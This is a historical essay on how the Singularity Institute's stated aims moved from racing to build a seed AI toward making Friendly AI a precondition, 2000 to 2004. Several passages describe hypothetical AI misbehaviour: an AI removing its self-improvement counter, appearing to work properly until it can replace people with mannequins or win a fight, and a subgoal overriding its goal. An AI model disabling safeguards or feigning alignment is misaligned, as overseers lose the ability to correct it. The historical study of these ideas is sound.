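The plan also includes a method for choosing between actions, which is to multiply the value of each possible future by its probability and add up the results. In Yudkowsky's example, one action gives a 30% chance of nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of a Singularity, while another gives 20% and 45%. If all other futures count as zero, the second action is better whenever the war is more than half as bad as the Singularity is good. He said he had never done such sums and that rough orders of magnitude were enough.

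His example has a single entry for the Singularity. Adding a separate entry for an AI that killed everyone could reverse the ranking of a fast project and a careful one. He did consider whether minds that began as human might turn out nicer than minds that began as AIs, but doubted that it made a difference. Even if it did, he argued, sabotaging AI projects to favour uploading would only make war more likely. He didn't think humanity could "afford to be picky" about what kind of Singularity it got.

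The section on losing the race to nanotechnology includes space stations where part of humanity might survive, and a store of AI research, perhaps in Australia, that could outlast a nuclear war. But Yudkowsky preferred to design a cruder seed AI in advance and build it soon after nanotechnology arrived. It would run on the enormously powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible, and make up for its lack of intelligence by searching through more options. He was interested in whether brute force could reach human ability.

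### Who might stop the project

Yudkowsky described a nightmare scenario in which the seed AI is almost ready to run and the institute's board loses its nerve. The board members are donors who liked the sound of the Singularity but never adjusted to the idea. They might meddle with the design and demand "unworkable Asimov Laws", after the rules in Isaac Asimov's fiction that forbid robots to harm people. Yudkowsky wanted the engineers to decide how to program the AI and to be free to leave with the code if the board interfered. He conceded that they might make mistakes, but he thought that political control would be worse.

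He took a similar view of governments, and thought supporters should oppose attempts to regulate AI and evade any regulations that passed. He suggested keeping copies of the work overseas and being ready to move to Australia or even China, and said the project might have to go underground.

None of this proves that he was indifferent to safety, since someone who cared a great deal about an AI's goals could also think that fixed rules would fail. His reason for trusting the engineers reveals more about his attitude. He wrote that whoever understood the AI intimately was unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal". The remark implies that some choices would be suicidal, but he seems to have thought that ordinary competence was enough to avoid them.

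### What newcomers would read

The plan's answer on whether to tone down the message for newcomers was "maybe", but it included a way to do so. Yudkowsky sorted writing about the Singularity by how familiar its readers were with the subject. Magazine articles and other introductory material should contain little that would shock. Websites mentioned in that material could go further, and the remaining pages were for people who had become seriously interested.

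Authors writing for newcomers could be vague about what a superhuman mind would do and let readers imagine whatever they could accept. Yudkowsky himself expected AIs to rewrite the Solar System molecule by molecule. But authors had to believe everything they wrote, and their version had to keep the same benefits and risks as the full story. They could present the attractions first, but it would be unethical to use them to persuade people that there were no risks.

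If the institute's writers followed this advice, an introductory page might leave a risk they took seriously for a later page. The plan is better evidence of what Yudkowsky thought, because he classed it with the pages for serious readers. He openly discussed evading the law and ending the human condition in it, so it is hard to believe that he kept quiet about a fear of AI to avoid causing alarm.

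### A private team in place of open source

In May 2000 Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". He was announcing a new version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, his account of how to build a seed AI, and he soon changed his strategy because of it. In a note he added to the plan after the institute's founding, he explained that his improved understanding might allow a team to build a seed AI with fewer resources, so an AI industry might be unnecessary. The institute did not plan to use open-source development at that point, and the long sequence of technologies had shrunk to three stages of a seed AI that a private research team would design. The old strategy remained a fallback in case the problem proved harder than expected.

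The goal of building a seed AI is the same before and after the note. A post to the Extropians list shows that Yudkowsky had given up open source by 23 September. Samantha Atkins, a list member who was not a founder, had asked by what right a small group would keep its technology behind closed doors. Yudkowsky replied that he had begun to think about how people might misuse the intermediate stages of a seed AI, then corrected himself to say he meant mainly the economic fallout. He was also no longer sure that an AI industry would help much. He did not give the risk of unfriendly AI, a later concern of the institute, as a reason for the secrecy.

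On his personal website, Yudkowsky later called everything he had dated 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". That covers the plan's aims as well as its method, but the remark is too broad to show when he gave up the aims.

### The institute's first statements

None of the 1,633 messages in the Extropians list's index for August 2000 has a subject line announcing the institute. The founders may have announced it in the last days of July, or on the Singularitarian list. Timelines doesn't quote the first capture of the institute's website, from 14 September. The earliest wording of the founding aim therefore comes from the founders' posts.

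On 28 August Yudkowsky posted about the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a US government research programme, signing as a research fellow of the institute. He complained that the people behind the programme had not also taken up the ideas of Eric Drexler, the field's best-known theorist, about nanotechnology's massive impact and "the need for safe development". A month after the institute's founding, he was calling for safety in the technology he had treated as the main threat in January.

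The clearest statement of the institute's purpose came six days later. Natasha Vita-More, a transhumanist artist, asked on the Extropians list whether the institute's direction was to study the coming Singularity and develop ways to deal with the massive growth of machine intelligence, or to exercise a belief system. Yudkowsky answered, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." He added that analysis had shown this to be much more promising than any other available course, and that "time is valuable".

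Vita-More's first alternative is close to the work the institute later became known for, and Yudkowsky dismissed it in one word. He may have been annoyed by the suggestion that he was running a belief system, so his short, irritable reply is limited evidence. But the reply is consistent with the plan on both aim and urgency, and another founder soon supported it.

A little over two hours after Yudkowsky's reply, Brian Atkins added that John Smart, who ran the website Singularity Watch, was already working on the "other stuff": spreading ideas about the Singularity, research into it and eventually conferences. Molloy then posted the text of Smart's site to the list. Smart wanted people to understand the Singularity and manage it as ethically as they could, and he welcomed readers who were not happy that it was coming. He also thought understanding it would help people's investments. Atkins's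 message suggests that the founders saw preparing society for superhuman AI as a separate job from their own.

### Scoring the documents

The plan gets a no on all five signs, as the Singularitarian list's 1999 charter did. Speed and Mission are clear, since Yudkowsky urges haste throughout and the purpose is to build an AI. Condition is a no because he would have run Elisson as soon as it seemed able to go all the way and adequate hardware was available. Danger is a no because he had named nanotechnology as the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, though a generous reader might count the remark about suicidal choices. Safe design is a no because he expected the AI to be benevolent but did not make its benevolence part of the work.

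The exchange of 3 September supports equally firm answers on Speed and Mission. It doesn't mention Safe design or Condition, but it is too short for those omissions to be evidence. Vita-More's question did give Yudkowsky a chance to mention a danger from AI, and he didn't, which is weak evidence for answering no on Danger.

Yudkowsky's post of 23 September is harder to classify. Samantha Atkins had suggested that, on his own optimistic view, more intelligent minds would be better able to see moral questions clearly and make friendlier decisions. He agreed, but stressed that he meant an ability and not a tendency. He wrote that he had made the mistake of missing this distinction himself in the early days, around 1996. When she objected that nobody could be fully confident of what would develop from an AI, he agreed.

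The central idea behind Friendly AI is that if intelligence makes good decisions possible but not likely, somebody has to give the AI the tendency to make them. In this post, however, Yudkowsky still considered AI the most important project and the one most likely to succeed. He did not state the idea as an aim or call AI a threat. On a strict reading, the answer for Safe design is still no. A generous reader could answer yes, but only by inferring an aim from a remark about how minds work.

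The word "Friendly" in the institute's tax return for 2000 can't show that safe design was part of the aim by September, because charities normally file a return after the end of the year it covers.

The brackets for Speed and Mission can therefore start no earlier than 3 September 2000. Those for Safe design, Danger and Condition could start as early as 1 January, because only the plan is long enough for a sign's absence to be good evidence. If the website page captured on 14 September set out the institute's aims and showed none of these three signs, it might move that start date more than eight months later.

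## Late 2000 to 2002: Friendly AI joins the goal of speed

Yudkowsky had called AI dangerous months before the institute existed. On 13 March 2000, in an argument on the Extropians list with a member who posted as Otter, he wrote that AI motivations were a coin flip: "They might be nice, they might wipe us out." Otter agreed. Both also thought that nobody can coerce a sufficiently advanced mind, even by writing its source code, and that nobody knew whether such a mind would acquire motives of its own or keep its original ones. On these assumptions a designer can do little to improve the odds, which may be why the plan Yudkowsky had released ten weeks earlier contained no work on making the AI benevolent. By the autumn he believed that a designer could do a great deal, and he called this work Friendly AI.

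### The first use of "Friendly AI"

The name "Friendly AI" came up in answers to other people's questions. In early September 2000, an Extropians thread that began as congratulations to "Eli, Brian" turned into a discussion of why an AI would want to be friendly. On 5 September, Yudkowsky told one member that resenting requests for help was a product of human evolution, which an AI would not share. He argued that if all ultimate goals are arbitrary, a superintelligence should do what people ask "for lack of anything better to do".

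Two hours later, in a reply he signed as the institute's research fellow, Yudkowsky used the phrase "friendly AI" in lower case. Michael Lorrey had imagined that ways of controlling an AI would be a primary area of the institute's research. Yudkowsky answered that one does not do research in this area but "gets it right the first time." He wanted an AI that was its designers' friend and could therefore be trusted to recover from their mistakes.

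The capitalised term appeared on 14 September, the day the institute's website was first captured, when Yudkowsky wrote that at some point he would have to put other work aside and "go write a Webpage specifically about Friendly AI". Its first use can therefore be dated to between 5 and 14 September 2000, though an earlier example may exist on another mailing list. The lower-case phrase is harder to date. Yudkowsky didn't use it when he announced *Coding a Transhuman AI* on 18 May, but that announcement was only a few lines long.

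More than two years before the post of 14 September, Yudkowsky had argued that an AI needed no initial goals from its programmers, because a goal system has a logic of its own. By the time of the post, he thought programmers could supply default goals, for use if life turned out to have no objective meaning. He thought he could write a complete set of instructions immediately if he had to, but only with "some dangerous shortcuts", mostly temporary reliance on trustworthy humans. He expected to know enough to avoid these shortcuts by the time the seed AI was finished, so he planned to work on safety while building it.

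When Yudkowsky told Samantha Atkins in his post of 23 September that intelligence gives a mind the ability to make friendlier decisions but not the tendency, he had already decided to write about how to supply the tendency. On 29 September he quoted a working definition from his draft. Under this definition, an AI would be at least a partial success if it destroyed or modified no sentient being without permission, and tried to fulfil legitimate requests after checking for unintended consequences.

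That autumn Yudkowsky gave a talk on friendly AI at a Foresight Institute gathering, with Marvin Minsky in the audience. Minsky suggested that an AI told to solve the Goldbach Conjecture, an unproved statement about prime numbers, might kill everyone to stop them from interfering. In October Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that Minsky hadn't got very far with the problem. He described the scenario as a subgoal overriding the goal it was meant to serve, which he evidently considered an elementary error.

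On 6 November, two months after denying that Friendly AI was a subject for research at all, Yudkowsky admitted that he "used to be somewhat cavalier about the issue of Friendly AI". He said this was mainly because he had assumed by default that morality was objective. If right and wrong are facts, a sufficiently intelligent machine might discover them without help. He wrote that he had now given up this way of thinking and was spending as much time on Friendly AI as anyone could wish.

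### The announcement of April 2001

The institute's notice of its tax-exempt status, as the Foresight Institute published it, opens with the news and then explains how to make a tax-deductible donation. Neither sentence concerns the institute's aims. The shorter version that Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians list ends with "the world moves just a little closer to the horizon". The horizon is presumably the Singularity, so he was presenting the tax status as progress towards it to people who knew his work.

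In the next sentence of the Foresight Institute version, the Singularity Institute "currently analyzes" seed AI, Friendly AI and the Singularity. A parenthesis explains Friendly AI as "goal architectures for benevolence". The institute was still studying these subjects and had not begun to program an AI. Friendly AI has the same standing in the list as the design of the AI's intelligence.

The institute was also "beginning to evangelize Friendly AI to other AI projects". This is the closest thing to a warning in the notice, since there would be little point in urging other developers to adopt benevolent designs if their AIs would be benevolent anyway. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wrote that the institute hoped to employ at least one "Friendship Evangelist", who would advise other projects and sign their confidentiality agreements. He couldn't sign them himself because he expected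 to be lead researcher when coding began on the institute's own AI.

The last sentence from the institute gives its long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity" by designing, developing and teaching the seed AI that would become the first AI to surpass human intelligence. "Directly" excludes the work of preparing society that the founders had left to John Smart. "First" implies arriving ahead of others, though the sentence contains no call to hurry. The word "Friendly" does not appear, although "teaching" could include lessons in benevolence.

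The notice clearly does not meet the Mission criterion. Whether it meets Safe design depends on how strictly one reads it. Taken as a whole, it suggests that the institute meant its own AI to be Friendly, since it would hardly have recommended such a design only to its competitors. But the notice lists benevolence among the things the institute studies and promotes, not in its purpose, so a strict reader could conclude that it does not meet the criterion.

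### What *Creating Friendly AI* said about danger

Ten days after the mailing-list notice, Yudkowsky (2001) used *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* to release a draft for comment. He had planned a small paper, but it ran to 740 kilobytes, more than twice the length of the rest of *Coding a Transhuman AI*. The draft's table of contents lists sections on a "controlled ascent" and on policy, with minus signs beside regulation and relinquishment and a plus sign beside "selective support". The later reprint of version 1.0 has the same headings and signs, so the main arguments very probably date from April 2001, even if an editor has changed individual sentences.

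Yudkowsky's argument about danger begins with the programmers. He thought they were nearly certain to make errors, so an AI's design had to let it recover from them. An AI that treats its goals as only probably correct can fix a mistaken goal. But it cannot correct a flaw in the goal system itself unless it can represent the possibility of such a flaw. The programmers therefore have to provide for such corrections while they can still change the AI from outside.

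Programmers may have less time than they expect to teach an AI benevolence, because the point at which it can start a hard takeoff depends on its computing power and its skill at rewriting its own code, not on how much they have taught it. Yudkowsky illustrated this with Eurisko, Lenat's self-modifying program. When Lenat switched it on, the only safeguard was that a hard takeoff was in fact impossible. Yudkowsky thought the risk had been tiny but real, and he was disturbed that, as far as he knew, nobody had considered it. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, by contrast, had calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, although the alleged chance was only three in a million.

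Yudkowsky expected no second chance if the takeoff went wrong. He wrote that an unfriendly AI loose on the Internet would be "a total loss for humanity", and that one in a basement, connected only to a text terminal, probably would be too. The answer on danger is therefore yes. He also called AI an existential risk, and noted that "badly programmed superintelligence" was fourth in Bostrom's list of eleven possible sudden extinctions, sorted by probability. That passage cites Bostrom's article by its 2002 date, so someone may have added or changed it after 2001.

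Yudkowsky gave no overall probability of disaster, but several of his estimates were reassuring. He thought individual commercial systems were unlikely to threaten humanity and certainly posed no threat in April 2001. He expected Friendliness to take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the AI. He also hoped that the projects closest to a takeoff would be the most aware of the problem. In his worst case, computers were so powerful that a developer could produce an AI by brute force. He wrote that humanity might then survive ten competing leading projects, but not a hundred.

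His case for precaution rested more on the stakes than on the odds. He compared an AI that could affect billions of people with one that controlled traffic for a few million. Since 0.1% of six billion people is six million, a 0.1% chance of the powerful AI deserved as much weight as the certainty of the traffic controller. He didn't accept such arithmetic as a complete guide, but he concluded from it that designers should prepare for the most powerful AI they could imagine. He wanted them to solve the problem by such a wide margin that success would look easy in hindsight.

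### The safeguards

Yudkowsky wanted an AI to be ready for a takeoff by the time one was even remotely possible. For primitive systems he proposed an "improvements counter", which ordinary programmers could add without solving any research problem. Suppose a program normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself a day. The counter checks the total after every improvement, because a fast machine could improve a great deal in an hour. If 50,000 improvements accumulate without a programmer's approval, the program stops trying to improve itself and alerts the staff. If the total still reaches 51,000, the program saves its state and shuts down.

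He recommended this for every self-improving program, even if its makers weren't aiming at general intelligence, but he called it "only a makeshift safeguard". It could miss a takeoff made up of a few very good improvements, and a more capable AI might remove the counter as a fault in its code. The AI therefore had to understand and accept that it should slow down because improving without outside guidance might make it unfriendly.

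He called such a pause a controlled ascent, in which an AI able to take off would hold back while the programmers finished work on its goals. The prospect made him "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous", and he thought no well-designed AI would accept a permanent delay.

The rules were lighter for commercial developers who believed that their AI might eventually surpass human ability. These developers were to add each structural safety feature one stage before it became necessary, and to aim for the tenth of the content that would provide nine tenths of the benefit. They did not have to solve the whole problem before they started.

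The institute issued its "SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI" alongside version 1.0 on 15 June 2001, according to the Wikipedia text in *Yudkowsky*, which compares them to the Foresight Guidelines on nanotechnology safety. In the preface to the longer work, Yudkowsky described the institute's guidelines as recommendations for developers, including features that current systems might soon need in order to stay compatible with later safety work.

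Some of the guidelines' wording survives in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003), which Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote two years later. He complained that terms such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" had no rigorous definitions. One recommendation concerned changes to an AI's highest goals, and another was that the AI model the causal process that had created it. An AI with such a model can consider whether its designers made a mistake in its design. These recommendations are about how to build an AI, and the surviving fragments contain no advice to wait before building one.

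### Why Yudkowsky still opposed delay

In its policy section, *Creating Friendly AI* presents the danger of AI as a reason for speed. Yudkowsky observed that growing computing power makes it easier to build an AI, because brute force can replace understanding, but does not obviously make it easier to build a friendly one, since that depends on design. Each year of delay therefore lets less capable people build an AI without giving them any better idea of how to make it safe. He thought someone might even create one by accident with roughly a thousand times the power of a human brain in one computer, or a million times across a network.

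He concluded that developers should create a Friendly AI "shortly after the first point where AI becomes computationally feasible". The older argument that AI should come before nanotechnology supported the same conclusion, since a safe AI would reduce the risk from nanotechnology more than safe nanotechnology would reduce the risk from AI.

He weighed caution against delay most directly when he discussed how long a controlled ascent should last. Its length had to be "small relative to the variance in speed between AI projects", so a careful project with close rivals could delay very little. As a hypothetical example, if the next project is two years behind, a one-month pause adds little risk of being overtaken. If ten projects are within a few weeks of one another, the same pause could let the least careful of them take the lead.

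Yudkowsky rejected both bans and regulation as ways to slow everyone down. The computer scientist Bill Joy had argued in 2000 that "we" should relinquish such technologies. Yudkowsky replied that humanity wasn't united enough to do this, and that a ban would leave the work to the countries and groups that ignored it while computers kept improving. He thought regulation would produce rules that sounded strict but didn't work, such as unbreakable Asimov Laws, and that no court could verify that an AI was Friendly.

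Yudkowsky also thought that fear of extinction distorted people's choices. In his example, one option carries a 20% existential risk. The other offers a supposed 5% chance of escaping all risk and a 95% chance of running a 90% risk. People may prefer the second option because it offers hope of escape, although it leads to disaster 85.5% of the time. The example supports accepting the smaller risk, but this conclusion depends on the numbers. A reader who thought that Friendliness was much harder than Yudkowsky did would put the risk of building AI promptly well above 20%.

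He himself recommended that people choose the technology they like and "try to accelerate it". He explained that the institute had launched a Friendly AI project because it felt that Friendly AI should arrive before other technologies. Speed and Mission are both a clear no.

It is unclear whether Friendliness counted as a condition in this period. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who planned to do something about Friendliness had to do it before the AI passed human intelligence. Read generously, this sets a condition on the decisive step, but it doesn't meet a strict standard because programmers could write the AI, run it and let it improve itself while they were still working on its goals.

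### Flare and a theory of intelligence

The institute kept working on tools for building an AI. On 23 July 2001, five weeks after version 1.0, it launched an open-source project to develop Flare, the programming language that Yudkowsky's January 2000 plan had put at the start of the work. Flare's developers borrowed features from Python, Java, Lisp and other languages, and designed the specifications with seed AI in mind.

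Two versions of the institute's Wikipedia article give different reasons for the end of the Flare project. According to the 2005 text in *Yudkowsky*, the institute shelved it in less than a year, after deciding that inventing a language for AI had merely reflected ignorance of the theory. According to the 2011 text in *Singularity Institute*, it lapsed because more attention went to the problem of Friendly AI. The 2005 explanation is more credible because it is closer to the events and more embarrassing to the institute, while the 2011 one suits the reputation the institute had by then. Flare's end is therefore poor evidence that safety was displacing the work on intelligence.

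The institute's next major publication also supports the earlier explanation. On 7 April 2002 it released *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a chapter for a forthcoming book on general AI. The chapter developed the theory in *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (May 2001), which was as long as a short book and described how one might begin to design such an AI. In November 2005, the *Yudkowsky* text still called the chapter the institute's most detailed public theory of AI. At that time, the institute tentatively planned to write the AI itself in C++ or Java.

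Publishing this theory could have helped careless developers as well as careful ones. The founders may still have worried about careless developers, since they were also trying to persuade other projects to adopt Friendly designs. But they evidently didn't yet think progress on intelligence should wait until the safety work had caught up.

In June 2002 a member of the Extropians list objected that absolute control by an AI would be intrinsically evil. Yudkowsky, who took for granted that he would be building a Friendly AI, doubted this but answered that if the objection could persuade people in general, "my responsibility is to build a Friendly AI" able to judge the objection's force.

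### The website of October 2002

On 1 October 2002 the institute replaced much of its website. Yudkowsky's announcement lists *What is the Singularity?*, *Why Work Toward the Singularity*, an FAQ, a page on small donations and twelve short introductory articles. Their subjects include Friendly AI, seed AI, activism, nanotechnology, uploading and the use of AI as a "Singularity strategy". Nothing in the list mentions danger or risk, though an article on Friendly AI could have contained a warning.

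The title *Why Work Toward the Singularity* already presents the Singularity as a goal. A passage from the page survives in *singularity summit 09* (2009), a post on a technology-policy blog that recommended the page seven years later. In the passage, the institute asked why the Singularity was "worth doing" and said it couldn't speak for all its supporters. It guessed that many felt they were living at a decisive time and could do humanity a great service if they made "the right choices for the right reasons".

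The passage contains no call for haste and no warning about AI. The phrase about right choices implies that people could make wrong ones, but not what would happen if they did. The institute could have revised the page between 2002 and 2009, and a blogger recommending it might have left out a warning that appeared elsewhere on it. An archived copy of the page from late 2002 would settle both points.

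The FAQ of the same date is better evidence on speed. The extract that Emerson reprinted in May 2004 explained how to accelerate the Singularity. If that text had not changed since late 2002, the new website covered Friendly AI while still treating acceleration as desirable. The two goals were compatible if, as *Creating Friendly AI* argued, the safest course was to build the right AI early.

### The signs at the end of 2002

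In the scores below, "doubtful" means the answer depends on whether the reading is strict or generous. A dash means the text is too short, or too little of it survives, to support an answer.

| Text | Safe design | Danger | Condition | Speed | Mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' posts, September 2000 | Yes | Doubtful | No | No | No |
| Notice of tax-exempt status, April 2001 | Doubtful | – | – | – | No |
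| *Creating Friendly AI* 1.0, June 2001 | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | No | No |
| New website, October 2002 | – | – | – | No | No |

The appearance of safe design as a goal can be dated to between 1 January and 14 September 2000. On the later date, Yudkowsky wrote of his ability to create a Friendly AI. A looser reading could move the end of that range to 5 September, when he remarked on building an AI that is one's friend. If only texts issued by the institute itself count, the goal was present by the draft of 18 April 2001.

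A post from 7 September 2000 is doubtful evidence of concern about danger. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence might see no particular difference between humans and other matter, and use people "for spare parts", but he was explaining the possibility under discussion and did not say how seriously he took it. Yudkowsky's own concern goes back to the coin flip of 13 March 2000. Concern appeared in the institute's own publications by June 2001 at the latest, and probably in the April draft.

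On a generous reading, Condition appeared with *Creating Friendly AI* in April or June 2001, but on a strict reading it had not appeared by the end of 2002. Speed and Mission had not appeared by then on either reading. The bracket for Mission can start no earlier than 1 October 2002. The same limit applies to Speed if the reprinted FAQ matches the original. If it doesn't, the last firm evidence of haste is from 15 June 2001, in a work that also described an unfriendly AI as a total loss for humanity.

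## 2003 and 2004: safety becomes a condition for building

On 30 April 2003 Yudkowsky posted an update on the institute to SL4. According to the summary in Timelines, he wrote that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract the programmers with a book on rationality. The summary mentions neither danger nor haste, but it is too short to be evidence on either. It shows that Yudkowsky wanted a director ten months before the institute announced Emerson's appointment.

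Yudkowsky's November 2002 fundraising appeal, *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, better shows how he was presenting the work at the time. He asked readers to consider "humanity's continuing acceleration toward the Singularity" together with the question of Friendly AI. He counted "developing as much specific Friendly AI theory as possible in advance" among the fellowship's first steps. This comes close to the Condition sign, but it doesn't commit him to waiting until there is enough theory.

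### The argument with Bill Hibbard

Nine days after the update, Hibbard (2003) sent *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, a critique of the institute's guidelines, to SL4 and a mailing list on general AI. He took for granted that the institute had a doctrine of AI safety. He examined three of its documents (the guidelines, a companion list of design features and *Creating Friendly AI*) and argued that the doctrine was wrong.

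His main objection was political. He expected companies and governments to own the most powerful AIs and to give them goals such as profit or military power. He argued that only a strong public movement could force these owners to protect everyone's interests, and that it would need a government agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules. He thought the institute relied too much on the good intentions of individual researchers.

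Yudkowsky answered within hours, signing as the institute's research fellow. He thought few people wanted to destroy the world, and that the danger came from people who might do it by accident. Someone with enough computing power might produce an AI by brute force without understanding it, and the AI "would not hear what they thought they had said". He argued that people who fought over which values to give an AI were therefore "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide".

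Yudkowsky and Hibbard were picturing different technologies. Yudkowsky listed six assumptions that he found in Hibbard's argument and rejected them all, including the claims that AIs amplify their users' aims as any other tool does, that everyone's AI improves at roughly the same rate, and that an official can inspect a design and tell whether it is safe. Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that "goes FOOM", his term for a hard takeoff. He was willing to leave programs that couldn't do this to ordinary politics, however large their social effects.

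Goertzel joined the discussion on 23 May and said the main disagreement was over the speed of the takeoff. He thought regulation and peer review might help in a gradual takeoff, while much of what the institute said was more relevant to a sudden one. Hibbard replied on 26 May that the first intelligent machines could be decades away, and that years or decades more would pass between them and the Singularity, giving regulators time to act. Without regulation, he put the probability of unsafe AI close to 1.0. He described the institute's policy as allowing AI without regulation, and rejected it because he too feared an unsafe outcome.

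On the same day, Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would improve the chances of a "safe Singularity". He said no one who proposed regulating AI had yet been able to do so. Hibbard answered that his case rested on the danger of having no regulation, and that he didn't claim to have all the answers about how to regulate.

Hibbard proposed that an AI should learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and treat that happiness as its reward. Yudkowsky objected on 29 May that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy such a goal. He argued that the AI would appear to work properly until it was able to replace people with mannequins, or until it calculated that it could win the resulting fight. Hibbard replied that any truly intelligent mind would build a model of the world in which human happiness meant family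 life, freedom, friends and meaningful work. He added that he took pleasure in hearing his wife sound happy, but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

His answer shows that an intelligent AI would understand what makes people happy, but not that it would care. It could know that a mannequin isn't happy and still count the mannequin's smile as a reward.

The exchange clearly meets the Danger sign. The institute had already met it by June 2001, but in May 2003 Yudkowsky went further and predicted disaster from a living researcher's design, which he called "invariably fatal". He also thought that the known faults of democracy, applied to the Singularity, would produce "predictable kills".

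He had also become less hopeful about safety work. In 2001 he had expected Friendliness to take only a small share of the programming effort, but by May 2003 he considered a working model of Friendly AI "very hard" to devise. He told Hibbard that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless the researcher understood the subject well enough to have written them from scratch.

Yudkowsky called *Creating Friendly AI* "confessedly incomplete". A finished theory would have to describe an AI's morality entirely in terms of physical things, the information reaching the AI's senses, and computations it knew how to perform. He found it alarming that he didn't yet have the full specification, and said he was working on it. He did not say that the institute would wait for it before building anything, although Hibbard's attack on the theory's gaps gave him a good reason to mention such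 a policy if he had one.

On a strict reading, the bracket for Condition can start on 10 May 2003, the date of this reply. A more cautious reader might object that an argument with a critic isn't a statement of the institute's aims, and would then have to start the bracket on 15 June 2001, with *Creating Friendly AI*.

### The bulletin of May 2004

A year later, the condition appeared in the Singularity Institute's first bulletin, which Emerson sent out on 18 May 2004. The bulletin includes an update on an "upcoming software development project" to produce the world's first artificial general intelligence, in the form of a Friendly seed AI. A theoretical framework for the AI's intelligence was nearly complete, but the theory of Friendliness still needed a great deal of work. The institute said its policy was not to start any project with "a major potential for existential risk" until someone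 had proved that the net result would be positive for all of humanity.

This passage meets the Condition criterion on any reading, because the institute ruled out even starting the project, writing that it was "not yet ready to start building Friendly AI". It also asked for proof, a much stricter standard than Yudkowsky had set for commercial developers in 2001. The passage meets the Danger criterion too, since the institute treated its own project as a possible existential risk.

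The institute didn't specify what would count as proof under this policy or who would judge it. A "net" result can be positive even if some risk remains, particularly if the alternative is a careless AI or a war fought with nanotechnology. The policy also applied to starting the software project, not to the theory of intelligence, which the institute had nearly finished beforehand.

The appeal for donations contains the same condition in simpler words. The institute was looking for major donors to match up to $10,000 in gifts towards a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky. It described Friendly AI theory as the cornerstone of the AI project and said the theory had to be "sufficiently complete before the project can responsibly begin". The institute had an obvious motive to write this when asking for money, but the same condition appears in the project update, which was meant to recruit programmers.

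The FAQ extract gives three reasons for the institute's focus on AI research: AI was easier to start work on than links between brains and computers, a small organisation could do more to advance it, and it would probably arrive first. The extract concludes that "to accelerate the singularity, one should accelerate the development of Artificial Intelligence". In the next clause it adds that to protect the integrity of the Singularity, one should protect the integrity of AI, and it identifies this second task with Friendly AI. The passage therefore gets a yes on Safe design and a no on Speed. Danger is doubtful, because the need to protect AI implies that something could go wrong, but the extract names no threat.

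At the end of the bulletin, the institute described itself as a nonprofit "for the pursuit of Friendly AI and responsible intelligence enhancement". It expected this enhancement, which it also called "a safe singularity", to make problems such as Alzheimer's disease and AIDS much easier to solve. The word "safe" implies that a Singularity could be unsafe, but the description is otherwise about benefits. The absence of a call for haste is weak evidence on Speed, since the institute's short self-description in April 2001 hadn't urged haste either.

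The table uses the same marks as the one for 2000 to 2002.

| Passage in the bulletin | Safe design | Danger | Condition | Speed | Mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal for Yudkowsky's salary | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| FAQ answer on the choice of AI | Yes | Doubtful | – | No | No |
| AI project update | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Closing self-description | Yes | Doubtful | – | Doubtful | No |

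This mixture is probably due partly to the FAQ answer being older than the project update. Still, whoever put the issue together saw no need to choose between the passages, and the two views are compatible. Suppose the framework for intelligence needs another six months and the theory of Friendliness another three years. Under the institute's policy, hiring more people to work on the framework wouldn't let building start any sooner, but finishing the theory a year early would let it start a year sooner. An organisation bound by such a policy would therefore accelerate the Singularity by paying for safety research.

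That reconciliation works only for the institute's own project. The FAQ recommended accelerating AI in general, which would also help developers who had no theory of Friendliness and no policy of waiting. In the same issue, the institute advertised an article called "Why We Need Friendly AI" with the line "Why Moore's Law is no friend to Friendly AI research". Moore's Law is the regular growth in the power of computer chips, and the argument was presumably the one about brute force that Yudkowsky had used against Hibbard. A reader who accepted both items would have wanted AI to advance faster while computer hardware improved more slowly.

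Waiting also made little practical difference, because the institute could hardly have begun a large software project that spring even without the policy. The donors it thanked for March and April had given $8,600 in single gifts, and five others were giving a total of $280 a month. The development team had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky.

The institute kept preparing to build an AI. On 1 June, according to the Wikipedia text in *Yudkowsky*, it announced the British software engineer Michael Wilson as its second researcher, and it released a document to attract programmers, *Becoming a Seed AI Programmer*. The safety condition delayed building an AI, but building one was still the goal, so Mission remains a no.

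### "Devoted solely to creating the Singularity"

Three weeks before the bulletin, the blogger Nicolas Nova quoted a much blunter description of the institute in his post *The Singularity Institute*. The quotation begins with a prediction that humanity will become able to create smarter-than-human intelligence "in the next few years or decades". After an ellipsis, it describes the institute as a nonprofit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity".

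The bulletin includes a notice that the institute had updated its About page, where readers could learn about its "mission, board, staff and accomplishments". This notice and Nova's post don't establish that the institute replaced its old mission statement between 26 April and 18 May 2004. Nova didn't name the page that the quotation came from, and it may not have been the About page. The notice gives no details of the changes, and the institute had good reason to revise the page without changing the mission, because it had a new executive director and a new advocacy director to introduce. The notice is also undated. An item in the same issue about Emerson's appointment of 4 March refers readers to the About page, so the revision could easily have come before Nova's post.

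The two texts show that the old wording, which could have been written years earlier, was still public on 26 April, more than seven weeks after the announcement of Emerson's appointment. Emerson either hadn't noticed it, hadn't got round to changing it or didn't mind it. By 18 May the institute was also describing itself in terms of a "safe singularity".

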